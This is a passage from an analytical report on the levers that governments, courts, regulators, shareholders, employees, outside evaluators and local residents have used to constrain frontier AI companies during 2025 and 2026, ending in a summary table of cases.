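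OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The US government can therefore delay a frontier release within days, even without a clear law authorising it. Neither case shows that it could keep a model off the market for a year or stop a company from building one.

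### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree, and Anthropic let it pass. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026).

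The formal measures were narrower. The department sent Anthropic two letters labelling it a supply-chain risk, each under a different statute, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By April, after early rulings in both courts, Anthropic could not hold defence contracts but could still work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

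In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and that designation alone was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Judge Gregory Katsas said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

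Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

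So far Anthropic has kept both limits despite the Pentagon's demands, and its revenue has still grown rapidly. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Having several developers helped the government because it could turn to another supplier. It also makes military AI harder to limit, since one company's refusal only moves the work to another.

### What new laws have made companies disclose

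The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories document their models, adopt a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

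Much of what companies produce under the code goes to the European Commission's AI Office rather than the public, but the Act itself requires a public summary of the data used to train each model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's July 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 3% would be nearly $2 billion.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

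Most leading developers had already published frameworks after the Seoul summit, so the main change is that breaking one can now bring a penalty. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's July rate. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, after the law took effect. Such laws help outsiders see when a company changes course but do little to prevent the change.

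### Competition authorities

The FTC staff's January 2025 study of the cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers is not known to have led to a case against any of those partnerships. Reviews in Europe did not stop them either. Britain's competition authority declined to investigate three of them further:

- Amazon's stake in Anthropic fell outside its powers, because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the two companies' combined market share was too low.
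- Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic.
- Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never moved on to controlling it, so there was no new merger to review.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. Merger law is poorly suited to these deals because it depends mainly on who controls a company, while much of the suppliers' leverage comes from compute contracts.

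American officials came closest to undoing an investment tie between AI developers in the search case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That November the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value, make it harder to raise money and so help its larger competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

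Anthropic was asking a court to let a competitor keep owning part of it. That fits the consortium idea, but a start-up that simply needed the money would make the same argument. The department dropped its demand in less than four months. Google's stake has since grown to about $147 billion, and a forced sale would now be much harder to arrange.

In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI app as well as for search, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed.

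Narrower orders can work faster. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend new terms that would have kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers the following month. The authority could act quickly because it required only continued access to an existing service, which Meta could grant without selling or redesigning anything.

### What shareholders and boards can do

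Buyers in Anthropic's share sale got very little say in how the company is run. Its seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Public investors divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

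If the co-founders can't reach a majority, the special share follows the public's vote, which could then decide the matter. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Until then, the co-founders can keep it even after giving away 98% of their other stock. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to shield its leaders from shareholder pressure.

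Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Trustees at the time included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. The trust could in principle replace a majority of directors if Anthropic pursued growth at the expense of its mission. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would be a strong safety check, since the co-founders and employees can together overrule it.

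Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects (Anthropic). Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million of a listed company's shares (about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price) can sue if directors fail to do this. However, courts give directors wide latitude in striking this balance.

Public shareholders have little formal power at the other leading developers either. Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of Meta's votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of Alphabet's. Proposals to give every Meta share one vote have failed even though they won most of the outside vote. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its business, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares after the October 2025 restructuring.

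State officials helped to preserve the non-profit's control of OpenAI. The company had planned in December 2024 to end that control, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can intervene to protect charitable assets. Delaware also required that the non-profit's safety committee be able to halt a release. This was one of the clearest successes for outsiders, but it depended on OpenAI's unusual origins as a charity, and officials would have no such power over Google or Meta.

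Investors can still influence, by selling their shares, a founder who outvotes them. In October 2022, after Meta's stock had fallen by well over half in a year, the investment firm Altimeter publicly asked Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by 20% and capital spending by at least $5 billion. Within weeks Meta dismissed 11,000 employees. Its capital spending fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, then rose to $39 billion in 2024, once investors wanted more AI spending.

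Investors can put more pressure on Anthropic than its voting rules alone allow, because its compute commitments may require it to raise more money. But investors are usually concerned with returns, and their pressure could push a company to speed up as easily as to slow down.

### Staff and evaluators

Employees have had more success than shareholders, partly because they are scarce and can leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge from its principles in February 2025.

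On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the staff revolt and investor pressure brought Altman back four days after the firing, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board existed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors, and it was one of the few bodies with formal power to stop the company. Employees overruled it, and many of them had stock whose value depended on the outcome.

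Staff have also won smaller disputes. In May 2024, after journalists published its exit terms, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Brockman dropped the second half of a planned political donation partly because of a staff revolt. In March 2026 OpenAI added an explicit limit on domestic surveillance to its new Pentagon agreement after criticism from staff and the public.

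Protest often fails when the company can replace the protesters. Google dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the contract continued. Leading AI researchers are harder to replace than most employees, but AI agents may weaken their position as they take over more research and coding, because a strike would then be less disruptive.

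Outside evaluators began working inside the labs only in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

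Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner's authority comes from the state, whereas these evaluators depend on the company's permission and can't block a release. At most, they could publish a critical report or resign publicly. They have had access for only a few weeks, so it is too early to expect evidence that they have changed a decision. The clause on redactions will matter most when a finding is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, since the company will have two reasons to want it removed.

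### Local opposition to data centres

Local residents can stop data centres from being built, even though they have no influence over AI models. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects by March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, shortly before the council was due to vote on it. The next month, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and started looking for another nearby.

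In August 2025 Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a data centre that would have needed city water and was reportedly meant for Amazon. The developer kept the site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. The change gave residents worried mainly about water much of what they wanted, though others had wanted no data centre at all.

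Opposition has also changed what companies offer. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and not to ask for local property-tax breaks. Local campaigns can affect where companies build and who pays, but they have not stopped the national build-out. A company that loses in one county can usually apply in another, and a council has no way to bargain over how a model is trained or released.

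### Why few companies might be easier to steer

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute gives governments an unusually practical way to regulate AI. Large training clusters are hard to hide, and officials can count chips and deny them to anyone who breaks the rules. A few suppliers dominate the chip supply chain, so a government can apply rules at ASML, TSMC or Nvidia instead of pursuing thousands of users. Inspections would be far more expensive if frontier training took place on ordinary computers in thousands of offices.

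The 2026 restrictions support part of this argument. A letter to Anthropic alone was enough to disable two models everywhere because the company ran them on servers it controlled. Rules for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone would cover every developer that has led Epoch's index since the start of 2025.

The best open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four to six months, so a restriction on the leaders' newest capability might hold for roughly half a year before people could download something similar. That can be enough time to fix vulnerable software, but a long pause would require governments to restrict trailing developers too. Smuggling also weakens chip controls.

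Enforcement is also much easier for the US government than for any other. All the leading labs are American, and foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of an American decision that their own governments had no part in. Other governments can regulate what companies sell in their markets, but a company may decide to stay out rather than comply. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

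### Why the same companies can be harder to restrain

Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery or bad faith. A regulator dealing with a few specialised companies may come to depend on them, because it needs their models to test, their engineers to explain the results, and perhaps their compute to run the tests. The companies also help to write the rules, and naturally favour ones they already follow.

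In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary process for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it for selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the criteria. Security may be a good reason to hide the details of a cyber test, but it would hardly justify hiding who must take the test or what counts as passing.

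Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards. If governments adopt the scale, the companies will have helped set the threshold at which officials intervene against them. But officials had no agreed scale when they suspended Fable 5, and the companies know the technical problem best. Anthropic says the eventual rules should be binding and apply equally to all frontier developers. The risk of regulatory capture would be smaller if independent researchers and smaller developers could see drafts and challenge them.

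A company can also become too useful for the government to restrain for long. The government restored Mythos 5 to operators of critical infrastructure two weeks after suspending it, before lifting the controls on other users. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a supply-chain risk. Because Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, a long suspension would cost them money too and give Anthropic powerful allies. If there were more competitors, the government could punish any one company more easily, as the Pentagon found when it turned to OpenAI, but it would have more difficulty monitoring compliance with a rule that applied to all of them.

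### A public research commons

One proposal would reduce dependence on the companies by giving universities and public agencies their own compute, data and access to models. The United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Its designers had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every three and a half weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

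Such a budget could support safety tests, smaller models, and research that companies have no commercial reason to do, but it could not produce an independent frontier model. It would also train people who could advise regulators without having worked for a lab. Publicly funded work would not automatically be independent of AI companies, however. The American pilot relied on contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and public money for compute may end up going to the large cloud providers. California's SB 53 took a first step toward a public cluster called CalCompute, which would depend on state budget funding.

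The main objection to spreading capability is that it can increase danger. A lab can suspend a model it hosts, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. More research sites would also give thieves more targets. In most of the race models, additional developers increase the risk of disaster, at least if each can build dangerous systems.

This objection is much stronger against publishing frontier weights than against funding outside research. A commons could let approved researchers examine a powerful model on secure public machines without copying it, and release only models whose risks are modest. This would create less competition, because nobody could build a business on a model they can only inspect. It could still give governments a second opinion on a company's safety claims, if the company had to supply the model.

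The table gives the main cases, with durations up to early December 2026.

| Case | Lever | Demand | What the company did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Licence for foreign access | Suspended both models, added a safeguard and promised earlier testing | Controls: 18 days; promises: no end date |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House request | Approved partners first | Launched with about 20 partners | 13 days |
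| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Exclusion from contracts | All lawful military uses | Refused and sued | Exclusion still in force |
| EU code and SB 53 | Laws with fines | Safety plans and incident reports | Most signed the EU code; Meta refused | Continuing |
| Google's AI stakes, 2024–25 | Antitrust case | Sale of the stakes | Kept them | Demand dropped in under four months |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | State power over charities | Non-profit control | Abandoned its plan to end it | Since May 2025 |
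| Meta's spending, 2022 | Falling share price | Lower costs | Cut staff and capital spending | About a year |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Staff letter and resignations | No military AI work | Let the contract lapse and renounced AI weapons | Pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Staff threat to leave | Altman's return | Reinstated him and replaced most of the board | Altman still in charge |
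| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Public commitments by the labs | Inside access | Admitted them, with limits on publication | Since October 2026 |
| Project Blue in Tucson, 2025 | Refusal to annex land | No data centre | Developer stayed outside the city and cut water use | Project continued |
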